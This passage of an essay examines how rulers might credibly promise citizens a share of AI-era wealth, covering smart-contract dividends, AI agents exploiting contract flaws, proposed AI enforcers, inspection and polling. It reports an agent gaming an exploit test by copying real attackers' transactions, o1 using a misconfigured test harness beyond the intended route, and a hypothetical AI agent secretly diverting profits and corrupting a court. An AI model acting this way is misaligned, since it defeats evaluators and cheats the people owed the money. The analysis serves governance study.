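The Treasury also argued that its regulations covered contracts and services. According to Levin, McDonald and colleagues in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*, the court answered that a contract needs at least two parties, and here there was only software on the other side. It also said that a service needs human effort. Asianet Newsable reports that the Treasury lifted the sanctions in 2025.

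This reasoning would protect a dividend contract from one kind of seizure, but if an unalterable program is not a legal contract, a citizen underpaid because of a coding error may have nobody to sue. The ruling also interprets a single American statute, which Willett noted Congress could update, and in Acemoglu and Robinson's model the rulers write the statutes. Levin and colleagues add that contracts somebody can still change may remain open to sanctions, so a dividend contract that its designers could repair would have less protection.

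Governments that cannot stop the code can also punish the people who write or use it. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* reports that a Manhattan jury convicted Storm in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. The jurors could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and conspiring to evade sanctions, and prosecutors asked to retry him on both. Rulers who wanted to end a dividend could likewise jail its programmers, close the exchanges where citizens turned tokens into cash, and make it a crime for shops to accept them. The payments would continue, but citizens would be afraid to use them.

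### Flaws that nobody can repair

Smart contracts secure more than $100 billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), and a single mistake in a contract's code can be enough to lose the money it holds. In November 2025 a thief stole more than $120 million from Balancer, a trading platform, by exploiting the way its code rounded numbers. AI agents can now find and exploit many such mistakes without help.

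Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, tested ten AI models on simulated copies of 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Together, the models produced working attacks on 207. Some models might have read about these thefts in training, so the researchers separately examined thefts that took place after the training data ended. Three models together still exploited more than half of those contracts.

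Xiao and colleagues then ran two models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both found two new flaws worth $3,694 in total, and running the cheaper model cost $3,476, so the search barely paid for itself. They also found that the amount an attacker could steal depended mainly on how much money the contract held, and hardly at all on how complicated it was. A contract that held a whole country's dividend would therefore attract far more effort from attackers than the contracts the models searched.

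AI agents were also better at attack than repair in other tests. On EVMbench, a test that OpenAI built with the investment firm Paradigm, the best model exploited 72% of the flaws and fixed 41.5%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, caution that the attack score comes from a selected subset of flaws and that most models ran only with their own makers' software. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CyberChainBench*, tested agents on 541 real incidents. The best agent scored 43.7% on attacks, based partly on how much money it took, and 23.4% on repairs.

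Only 153 of the 541 contracts had replaceable code, so the other 388 could not be repaired. Huang and colleagues counted a repair as successful only if it blocked the original theft and still let ordinary transactions through. One agent blocked the theft in 98.9% of cases but preserved ordinary transactions in only 1.1%. A repair that blocked ordinary transactions would protect the dividend fund from theft but also stop the dividend.

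Practitioners disagree about how much these flaws matter. CryptoPotato's *AI Coding Agents Have Made All DeFi Unsafe, Security Expert Says* reports that Manuel Aráoz, a co-founder of the security firm OpenZeppelin, told people in May 2026 to withdraw their money from every financial service that runs on smart contracts. His critics, most of whom work on such services, replied that few recent losses came from flaws in code. OpenZeppelin agrees, and it has no obvious reason to play down such flaws because it sells security services for smart contracts. It blamed most of the $3.4 billion that thieves took from crypto companies in 2025 on stolen credentials, operational failures and code that went live between audits. In April 2026 thieves took $285 million from one service, Drift Protocol, after what experts described as months of manipulating people.

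If a contract can be repaired, whoever holds the key to change it is a weak point. Thieves trick keyholders, and rulers could arrest them. Designers could reduce this risk by splitting the key among people in several countries. If there is no key, one undiscovered mistake in the code could empty the fund. Designers could reduce that risk by proving mathematically that the code does what they intend, which Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin expects AI to make easier. A dividend is a good candidate for such a proof because paying equal sums on fixed dates takes much less code than running a lending market.

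### Two designs for an AI enforcer

A smart contract can transfer only assets it already holds. It cannot collect a tax, which takes judgment and force. Forethought's 2026 paper considers how AI might supply both. In the paper's scenario, the United States and China expect AI to make one of them dominant but do not know which, and both would rather share the gains than gamble on winning. No higher authority could enforce their agreement, so the paper describes two ways AI systems might.

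In one design, each government would install an AI system that could damage that government's own interests if it broke the agreement. The damage would have to outweigh whatever the government could gain by cheating, and each side would inspect the other's system to check that it worked. Governments could also authorize an AI system to retaliate if the other side cheated, even when retaliation no longer served a purpose. Forethought compares this to Dead Hand, the Soviet system for launching a nuclear counterattack if the leadership was dead. An AI system could respond more proportionately, with a small penalty for a small breach.

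In the other design, the two governments would jointly create an impartial military to enforce the agreement, controlled by AI systems that would follow the agreed terms. Governments have never managed this with human soldiers, partly because any force strong enough to police great powers would be worth capturing. Forethought thinks AI systems could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify, because both sides would have designed them. It is fairly unsure whether any of this would work, though more hopeful than not, and it acknowledges that leaders may find such mechanisms too strange to trust.

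In a more ambitious version, rival states would hand all their weapons to AI systems that upheld a settlement between them. States now keep armies partly because a neighbour could break any promise not to attack once they had disarmed. The American states escaped this problem by giving a federal government control of force, but rival world powers have never trusted anyone enough to do the same. Compared with a human institution, AI systems could perhaps give stronger guarantees that they would follow a set of rules. Leaders would not need to trust them completely, because even an imperfect settlement could be better than a war.

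Supporters of this idea warn that such a settlement would serve whoever held power when the parties agreed to it. If the AI systems were loyal to leaders rather than to their countries, the leaders could take everyone else's wealth and make the arrangement permanent.

### When one side has no weapons

These proposals are all for rivals of similar strength, which rulers and citizens seldom are. The table uses Forethought's formulas to show how much the balance of strength matters, for a weaker side with different chances of winning. It assumes that the winner of a contest ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. It also assumes that each side cares about proportional gains, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much to it as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

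| Weaker side's chance of winning | Smallest share it would accept | Largest share the stronger side would give |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 99% |
| 10% | 0.03% | 60% |
| 5% | 0.02% | 37% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.9% |

Rulers who think this way would give up as much as 37% of the resources to avoid a 5% chance of losing everything in a revolution. This is more encouraging for citizens than Acemoglu and Robinson's model, where the elite weigh only their average income. But the second column shows how little the citizens might have to accept, and a hard bargainer would offer little more. If AI weapons cut the chance of a successful revolt to one in a thousand, rulers would give up less than 1%. Forethought also shows that, on average, the total gain from a deal shrinks as the likely winner becomes clearer, so the weaker side should try to settle early.

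The self-punishing system also depends on equality. China could back up a complaint about the American system with its own weapons, but unarmed citizens would have to trust the threat built into the rulers' machine. In the example economy, ending the 15% device would gain each member of the elite 61 per period, worth 613 over the discounted future, or about 1.2 periods of their entire income. To deter them, the system would have to destroy or hand over at least that much per member. If it shut down power stations, citizens would suffer with the elite, as Argentina's savers did when the currency law collapsed. It could instead transfer the elite's shares and land to citizens, but the army would then have to respect the new owners.

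A jointly built enforcer is even less useful when one side is weak. Leskelä describes a milder version, an arbitrator that AI systems would build together to verify one another's promises without punishing anybody. She argues that several builders of similar ability could each be fairly confident that no other had secretly biased the result. Rulers own the data centres and pay the engineers, so citizens might have no equivalent role unless enough engineers took their side during the crisis or a foreign government built the system for them. A foreign builder would bring back the problem of a guarantor who may lose interest.

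The exchange would also be unequal, unlike one between two rival states, which would each give up a chance to dominate the other. Rulers would permanently give up command of their army, while citizens would give up a chance to revolt that was about to disappear anyway.

### What would have to hold

Under either design, somebody must specify the terms, and the AI system must follow them. It must be impossible for anyone to retrain, replace or unplug the system, and it must control enough force or money to make the rulers pay. All four requirements must hold at once, which makes the test of failure rates harder to pass. If each had an independent 2% chance of failing in any period, the device would have a 7.8% chance of failing, just inside the 8.6% that impatient citizens in the example would accept. Patient citizens, whose limit is 2.4%, would need each chance to be no more than about 0.6%.

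AI has probably made the terms of a promise easier to specify, because the parties don't have to foresee every case. Forethought suggests that they could agree now on a question to put to a later AI model, though it admits that they would have to negotiate which model to use and how to word the question. It also suggests letting a later model cancel a deal that turned out to be badly conceived. That clause is risky for citizens, because the rulers may control the later model.

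A promise can also be kept and still fail because its terms were poorly chosen. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and sold their vouchers almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth. A device could forbid citizens to sell their future dividends, but then they couldn't borrow against them either.

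It is harder to make an AI system follow its terms as its designers meant them. a16z crypto's *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, from a firm that invests in blockchain companies, gives a small example. Researchers asked an AI agent to find the weakness in contracts that had been robbed and write a working attack. It succeeded in 10 of 20 cases, but it had looked up the real attackers' transactions and used them as a guide. Once the researchers prevented this, it succeeded in 2 cases, according to MPost's *When AI Agent Finds The Bug But Can’t Break The System*. The agent had done what it was asked in a way that defeated the purpose of the test. An AI enforcer told to pay out 5% of output might likewise find it easier to change how output is measured.

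OpenAI had reported a more striking case in 2024, in the system card (safety report) published with its o1 model. In one hacking exercise, o1 had to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text, but the computer failed to start. The model searched the network and found that the testers had mistakenly left open the software that managed their test machines. It used that software to start a new copy of the computer that displayed the text. OpenAI judged the behaviour benign, but noted that when the goal proved impossible the model had gathered extra resources and used them in an unexpected way. A hacking exercise is weak evidence about a system trained to uphold an agreement, but this one shows that an agent can use a gap its developers did not know they had left.

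To enforce a promise against its owner, an AI system would have to be beyond the owner's control, and no system today is. The most capable models run in data centres whose operators can retrain them, replace them or cut the power. Unalterable smart contracts come closer, but large AI models need far too much computing to run on a blockchain. A contract could hold the money and release each payment only when a model running elsewhere approved it, but whoever ran the model could then stop the payments.

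Unexpected behaviour of this kind is also a reason to keep an off switch. Developers can stop a test that goes wrong because they control the machines it runs on. If rulers could not turn off an enforcer, probably nobody else could either, even if it began taxing the wrong people or firing on a crowd. The switch could require the consent of both the rulers and the citizens' trustees, but the rulers could then refuse to turn the system off in a dispute over whether it had malfunctioned.

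Inspecting the system before installation would help only partly, because inspection can miss hidden loyalties. Leskelä raises the related problem that an AI system could change something in its surroundings before rebuilding itself to be easy to understand. Citizens would be even less likely than a rival AI system to notice such a change.

An AI system could manage a fund abroad with little force, as any trustee could, but it would need an army to tax the rulers. No government has publicly given an AI system independent command of an army, so for the near future an AI enforcer could at most manage wealth that rulers had already given up. Rulers would have to deposit that wealth during the crisis, which would be the hardest part of the promise.

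### AI that breaks the law for its owner

AI could also weaken promises that people made before it became powerful. Suppose two companies agree to share their profits from advanced AI, and one of them builds an AI agent to make its shareholders as rich as possible. The agent could set up a second agent that secretly earned money and sent it straight to the shareholders, bypassing the company, so the partner would have nothing to claim. The agent might also corrupt the court that heard the case. A partner that foresaw this would refuse to sign.

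The same trick would work against a dividend. In the example economy, suppose the elite's AI agents hid half of the elite's income from a device that collected a 15% tax. The device would still work as designed, but the citizens' gain would fall from 5% of output to 1.6%, and their average income from 61.1 to 57.3, almost what it would be under a bare promise.

One proposed remedy is law-following AI, meaning agents trained to refuse illegal acts even when these would benefit their owners. The two companies could agree to use only such agents and instruct them to treat the agreement as binding. A neutral inspector could check the agents without revealing trade secrets. Each company could also promise not to use AI in a lawsuit against the other unless both had equal access to it. The agreement would have gaps, but it would make a secret payment to shareholders much harder to arrange.

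Law-following AI agents can enforce promises between companies because neither company writes the law. Rulers can change the law, so they could repeal the statute behind a citizens' dividend, and the agents would then help them cancel it. To protect citizens, AI agents would have to put the original agreement above later laws, as judges in some countries do with a constitution. That would also stop an elected parliament from changing a bad agreement. If law-following AI replaced human soldiers, it could still protect citizens by refusing to fire on a peaceful crowd for as long as the law prohibited the shooting. But rulers who could change that law by decree could remove this protection within hours.

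## Whether citizens could check a device and would believe it

Citizens who relied on law-following AI soldiers would need to know who could change the law. Other devices raise similar questions. A device's reliability depends on its code, the courts behind it and the people who would like to break it, but citizens have to judge it by what they can see and whom they trust. Citizens in Acemoglu's model always know the odds, so their beliefs match the device's reliability. Real citizens would have to guess, and in a threat state they would act on that guess. The device's actual reliability would matter only afterwards, when the payments continued or stopped.

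### What doubt costs

Suppose the elite in the example economy offer a perfect device, but citizens can't distinguish it from a sham that would pay once and then stop for good, at a time when they could no longer revolt. Let p be the chance, in the citizens' view, that the device is sound. Let T be what its tax brings them in each period, as a share of output. A sound device is worth T to them on average. A sham is worth only (1 − β)T, a tenth as much, because it pays only in the present period. They will accept the device if

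T(p + (1 − β)(1 − p)) ≥ θ − μ.

Citizens would gain 5% of output from a revolt (θ − μ) and at most 8.9% from a tax (B). The less confident they are in the device, the higher the tax has to be to prevent a revolt, and if their confidence is below 51.4%, no tax is enough.

| Citizens' confidence that the device is sound | Tax it must promise | Each member of the elite, if it is sound |
|---|---|---|
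| 100% | 15% | 439 |
| 90% | 17% | 431 |
| 80% | 20% | 420 |
| 70% | 23% | 405 |
| 60% | 29% | 380 |
| 51.4% | 44% | 312 |

The device is equally good in every row, but the elite lose income as confidence falls. At 70% confidence they would get 405 each, the same as under the costliest repression. An elite with a sound device would therefore pay a lot to prove that it is sound. Raising citizens' confidence from 80% to 100% would be worth 19 per member in every period, or almost 2% of the country's output.

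The limit of 51.4% also applies to the vote, because democracy brings citizens the same B. If they think elections have a 60% chance of lasting and a program or a foreign trustee has a 40% chance, they will accept the vote and reject the device, whatever the true odds. Most people have heard of countries where elections have gone on for generations, but nobody has seen an unalterable dividend last that long.

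### Trust in a device that does not work

If citizens are fully confident in a sham device, they accept the 15% tax and receive 5.6 each in the present period and nothing after that. Their income averages 56.1, against 61.1 if they had revolted, and they have lost the chance to revolt. The elite gain from citizens' trust whether or not the device is sound, but they average 494 each with a sham, 55 more than with a sound device. A public signing ceremony is also a smaller sacrifice for them than giving up control of a tax.

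Citizens can trust an unsound device without anyone having lied to them, as Alaskans trusted their dividend formula for 33 years.

A good record would reassure citizens only slowly. The impatient citizens in the example can tolerate a failure rate of up to 8.6% per period. If a period is a year, a device that failed at that rate would have about a one-in-twenty chance of lasting 33 years, so citizens who wanted to be 95% sure that the rate was lower would have to watch a device run for 33 years without failing. Patient citizens, whose limit is 2.4%, would have to watch for 123 years. Democracy has a long but mixed record in dozens of countries. Ten countries that adopted the same device could build up 33 years of experience in a little over three years, but their combined record would be informative only if their rulers had similar reasons to break the device.

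### What there would be to inspect

Citizens in a crisis can't wait for the device to build a track record. Before they accepted it, somebody would have to read its terms, test the working system and find out who can override it. Later, somebody would also have to check that the payments arrive.

The terms are the easiest part to check, but only once someone has written them. When Anthropic announced its fund, it had not yet set the baseline value for further gifts of shares, The National reported. It also had not explained how it would govern the fund, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public*. Musk gave no details of how he would deliver his promised SpaceX shares to children.

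An ordinary citizen would depend on experts to test a working smart contract or AI enforcer. Because a smart contract's code is public, she could consult experts anywhere in the world and compare their answers. Only people whom the operator admits can examine a private AI system, and even they could miss a hidden loyalty.

Finding out who can override the device is the hardest task, because the inspector has to rule out overrides she doesn't know about. An engineer can count the keys she knows of, and a lawyer can list the laws that would let the government intervene, but neither can show that nobody has copied a key or that the generals would refuse an illegal order. Citizens could ask the rulers to try, in public, to stop a payment. If the rulers succeeded, the device would be unsound, but if they failed, citizens would learn little, since the rulers might not have tried very hard. A large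 standing reward for any official or engineer who demonstrated a way to stop the payments would be a better test, because insiders would gain by revealing what the rulers wanted to hide.

People can check payments most easily when everyone is due the same amount. Any parent could see whether one SpaceX share, worth about $148 when Musk made his promise, had arrived. Outsiders could not check a fund that supports nonprofits or selected groups in this way, because they cannot know who should have received what. The fund's legal form also affects what they can see. An American private foundation has to list its grants in a public tax return, but an LLC, such as Anthropic's or the one that Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan set up for their own giving in 2015, does not.

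| What to inspect | What a citizen can see for herself | Who could check the rest | Who might pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The terms | Whether a text exists, and what it promises her household | Lawyers and statisticians | A union, a party or a newspaper |
| The working system | Almost nothing | Programmers, or AI researchers with access to the model | The device's own budget, or a foreign government |
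| Who can override it | Almost nothing | Lawyers, engineers and former officials | A reward fund that the rulers deposit in advance |
| Whether payments arrived | Her own payment and her neighbours' | Auditors with the bank records and the list of recipients | A fixed share of the dividend |

### Who pays the inspector

Suppose citizens think that half of the devices rulers might offer are shams. Their 50% confidence is just under the limit, so they reject every offer. Now add an inspector who passes every sound device and catches four shams out of five. Citizens can then be 83% confident in a device that passes, and a tax of 19% prevents a revolt. If the inspector catches only half of the shams, confidence is 67% and the tax has to be 25%. If the inspector passes everything, confidence stays at 50%, so citizens also have to judge how well the inspector detects shams.

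Rulers would be willing to pay for an inspector who was likely to pass their device. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that issued mortgage bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and many top-rated bonds later defaulted. Citizens would want an honest inspection, but each would benefit from it whether or not she helped pay, so most would leave the cost to others.

Part of the dividend could fund inspection of the device. In the example, one per cent of the dividend is 0.05% of output, or $500 million a year in a country that produces $1 trillion. The recipients would have to choose the inspector, and the funding would have to continue after a critical report. Rulers would object to both conditions, because an organisation that large and answerable to citizens would have political power of its own.

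Citizens may also lack the time to check a device, because a thorough audit of a complex system takes months and a threat state may last only weeks. They would be in a stronger position if a union or party had engineers and lawyers ready when the crisis began. A fault found later would help them only if they could still act on it.

### How rival parties check an election

Elections have a cheap solution to the problem of paying the inspector, because the candidates want to catch each other cheating. Parties send their own agents to polling stations to watch the count and record the result. Observers from charities and foreign governments can use a sample of these local results to check the official total. A voter who doesn't understand the statistics can still trust the result if she believes that the party she supports would complain about anything wrong.

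An independent vote count can work even against a dictator. In 1988 Chile held a referendum on whether General Augusto Pinochet should stay in power. Opposition volunteers reported the count from polling stations across the country to the opposition's own centre. That night, the government published early figures that favoured Pinochet, but the opposition's count showed that he had lost. Before the official result, the commander of the air force, a member of the ruling junta, told reporters that the opposition seemed to have won. Pinochet's colleagues might have acted differently if nobody outside the government had known the numbers.

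People can also distrust the results of reliable elections. After the 2020 American presidential election, courts rejected dozens of lawsuits and Georgia recounted its votes by hand, yet most Republicans continued to tell pollsters that Joe Biden had not won legitimately. Their party's leader had told them the same, and the system that relies on parties to warn citizens of problems has no remedy when a party gives a false warning.

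Nobody has the same incentive to check a device that a losing candidate has to check an election, because proving that the dividend has stopped doesn't put anyone in office. In a country with competing parties, the opposition might still check it. Where rulers have banned the opposition, the most likely critics are a union, exiles or a rival within the elite, and the rulers can arrest at least the union's members and the rival. A device that replaced the vote would therefore remove one of the best means of checking whether the device works.

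### Bargaining in the laboratory

In *The Political Coase Theorem*, Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (2014) used an experiment to test the claim behind Acemoglu's political Coase argument, that people fail to agree on efficient policies because they cannot commit. The players could make binding promises to varying degrees, and as the theory predicts, they did better as a group when they could commit to more.

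The result held when one player could commit to more than the other, as when rulers bind themselves while citizens promise nothing. It held even when the players had to shift political power between them before they could use the better commitment. This gives some support both to those who favour devices and to those who think power has to shift. However, only large improvements in commitment raised the total significantly. Players cooperated more than the theory predicted when they could commit to little, and less when they could commit to a lot.

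Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, studied the commitment problem itself. In each round, one student proposes how to split a resource worth a dollar, and another accepts or rejects the split. A rejection costs each of them 20 cents and starts a lottery, whose winner takes the whole resource in that round and every later one. The proposer's chance of winning is 30% in the first round and 70% in later rounds. The responder is therefore like the citizens, strong now and weaker later, and the proposer cannot commit to being generous after the odds shift.

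Tingley varied the chance that the game would continue after each round. At 30%, the lottery was worth 80 cents to the responder in the first round, and the proposer could match that by offering 73 cents at once. At 70%, the lottery was worth $2.13, but the responder could expect only $1.56 from accepting even the whole dollar in the first round, because later offers would be poor. Responders should therefore accept a good first offer when the chance is 30% and reject every first offer when it is 70%.

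The subjects were 72 students, 36 for each version. In sessions of 12, each student played every other student once, and then did so again. They earned an average of $17 in the short game and $24 in the long one, for about an hour. On the first pass, they rejected 55% of first offers in the short game and 54% in the long one. On the second pass, they rejected 51% in the short game and 63% in the long one, a difference in the predicted direction but statistically weak (p = 0.08). The difference was much clearer among offers of 70 cents or more, which students rejected 35% of the time in the short game and 61% in the long one.

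The theory predicted the direction of the difference much better than its size. Students in the short game rejected half of the first offers, although a deal was available, partly because proposers offered only 63 cents on average. Experience made the long-game players more suspicious. Tingley also ran the long game in a game theory class, for course credit. Students who played after a lecture on repeated games were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a first offer than those who played before it, though the margin of error included zero. If citizens learn the same way, those whose rulers have cheated them before will be the hardest to convince.

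None of Tingley's proposers could make a binding commitment, so the experiment did not test commitment by one side or by both. He left remedies to later work, including whether talk alone would help or a costly mechanism would be needed.

Students playing for a few dollars are poor stand-ins for a ruling family or a crowd facing soldiers, since nobody in the laboratory risks prison and each player decides alone. Tingley acknowledges that people such as military officers might respond differently, but sees no reason they would respond in the opposite direction. That seems right for the basic logic, so these experiments are modest evidence that fading power makes people refuse offers and that binding promises help. They don't show how often real rulers and citizens would reach a deal.

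They also don't test whether people would believe a commitment. The experimenters enforced the commitments that Galiani and colleagues studied, and the players had no reason to doubt them. A better test of devices would let the proposer buy a supposedly binding promise that was sometimes fake, and let the responder pay to inspect it. Researchers could compare a human referee, a published program and an AI arbitrator in the same game, and measure how confident responders needed to be before they gave up the lottery.

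### What Americans tell pollsters

Opinion polls come closer to real promises, at least in the United States, where AI companies have begun to pledge shares. The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June 2026, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. It told half of them that a senator had proposed a law requiring AI companies to "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". According to Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 69% of this half supported the idea. The other half were told that the senator was Bernie Sanders, and 64% supported it, a gap small enough to be chance. The question offered no "don't know" option, which probably raised both figures. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on* (2026) reports that 82% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans supported the version without Sanders's name.

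Another Verasight survey, on 3–8 June, asked about a thousand adults to tick every AI policy they would want from their state or federal government. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), a tax-and-dividend plan was the most popular choice, at 39.9%, while 8.7% wanted the government to do nothing. The two surveys show how much the question's format matters, since most people endorse a public stake when asked about it by itself, but only about 40% pick a dividend from a list.

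Support may also be less firm than it looks. CSAIP, a group that wants AI's gains to reach all Americans, worked with the polling firm Blue Rose Research to test 79 economic policies on a sample of 56,000. Respondents read short arguments for and against each policy and then had to choose a side. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports that 61 of the 79 still had more supporters than opponents, but that policies on jobs and training did significantly better than those on taxes or on ownership, the category that covers public stakes. CSAIP had no obvious reason to play down support for ownership.

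These answers are weak evidence about companies' voluntary offers. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would hold donated shares and could pay citizens directly. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) cites industry estimates that the stake would be 1% to 5%, far below the 50% in Verasight's question.

The June survey asked how AI companies had affected people's own finances, but not whether they expected to share in future gains. Of those asked, 12% said for the better, 25% said for the worse and 63% saw no impact. In a May survey of 1,000 adults, about 35% agreed that AI's benefits outweigh its risks and 37% disagreed (Verasight, *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks*, 2026). In another June survey, by Pew and cited in the Los Angeles Times, 71% expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next two decades and 5% expected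 more. That is a pessimistic view of wages, but someone who expects to lose her job to AI could still expect a dividend.

The June survey also asked about trust, but in relation to safety, not money. Only 9% of respondents thought the rules AI companies have proposed for their own industry were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies. When asked whom they trusted more to judge whether an Anthropic model was safe, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic and 56% did not know enough to say. Republicans, whose party held the presidency, were the most likely to choose the government, with 38% choosing it and 9% choosing Anthropic. A government-appointed inspector might therefore lose one party's trust at each change of president. Independent inspection is much more popular, with 89% wanting outside evaluators to review the most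 powerful AI systems before their release.

None of the 17 questions in that survey covered whether people expected a share of AI's gains, or whom they would trust to pay it out. Pollsters could usefully describe a particular fund, ask how likely it is to be paying every citizen in twenty years, and compare the answers with the confidence that the model requires of citizens. But the respondents would still be people who can vote out a government that cancels the payments. Citizens of a dictatorship would depend on the device alone, and they might not risk giving a pollster an honest answer.
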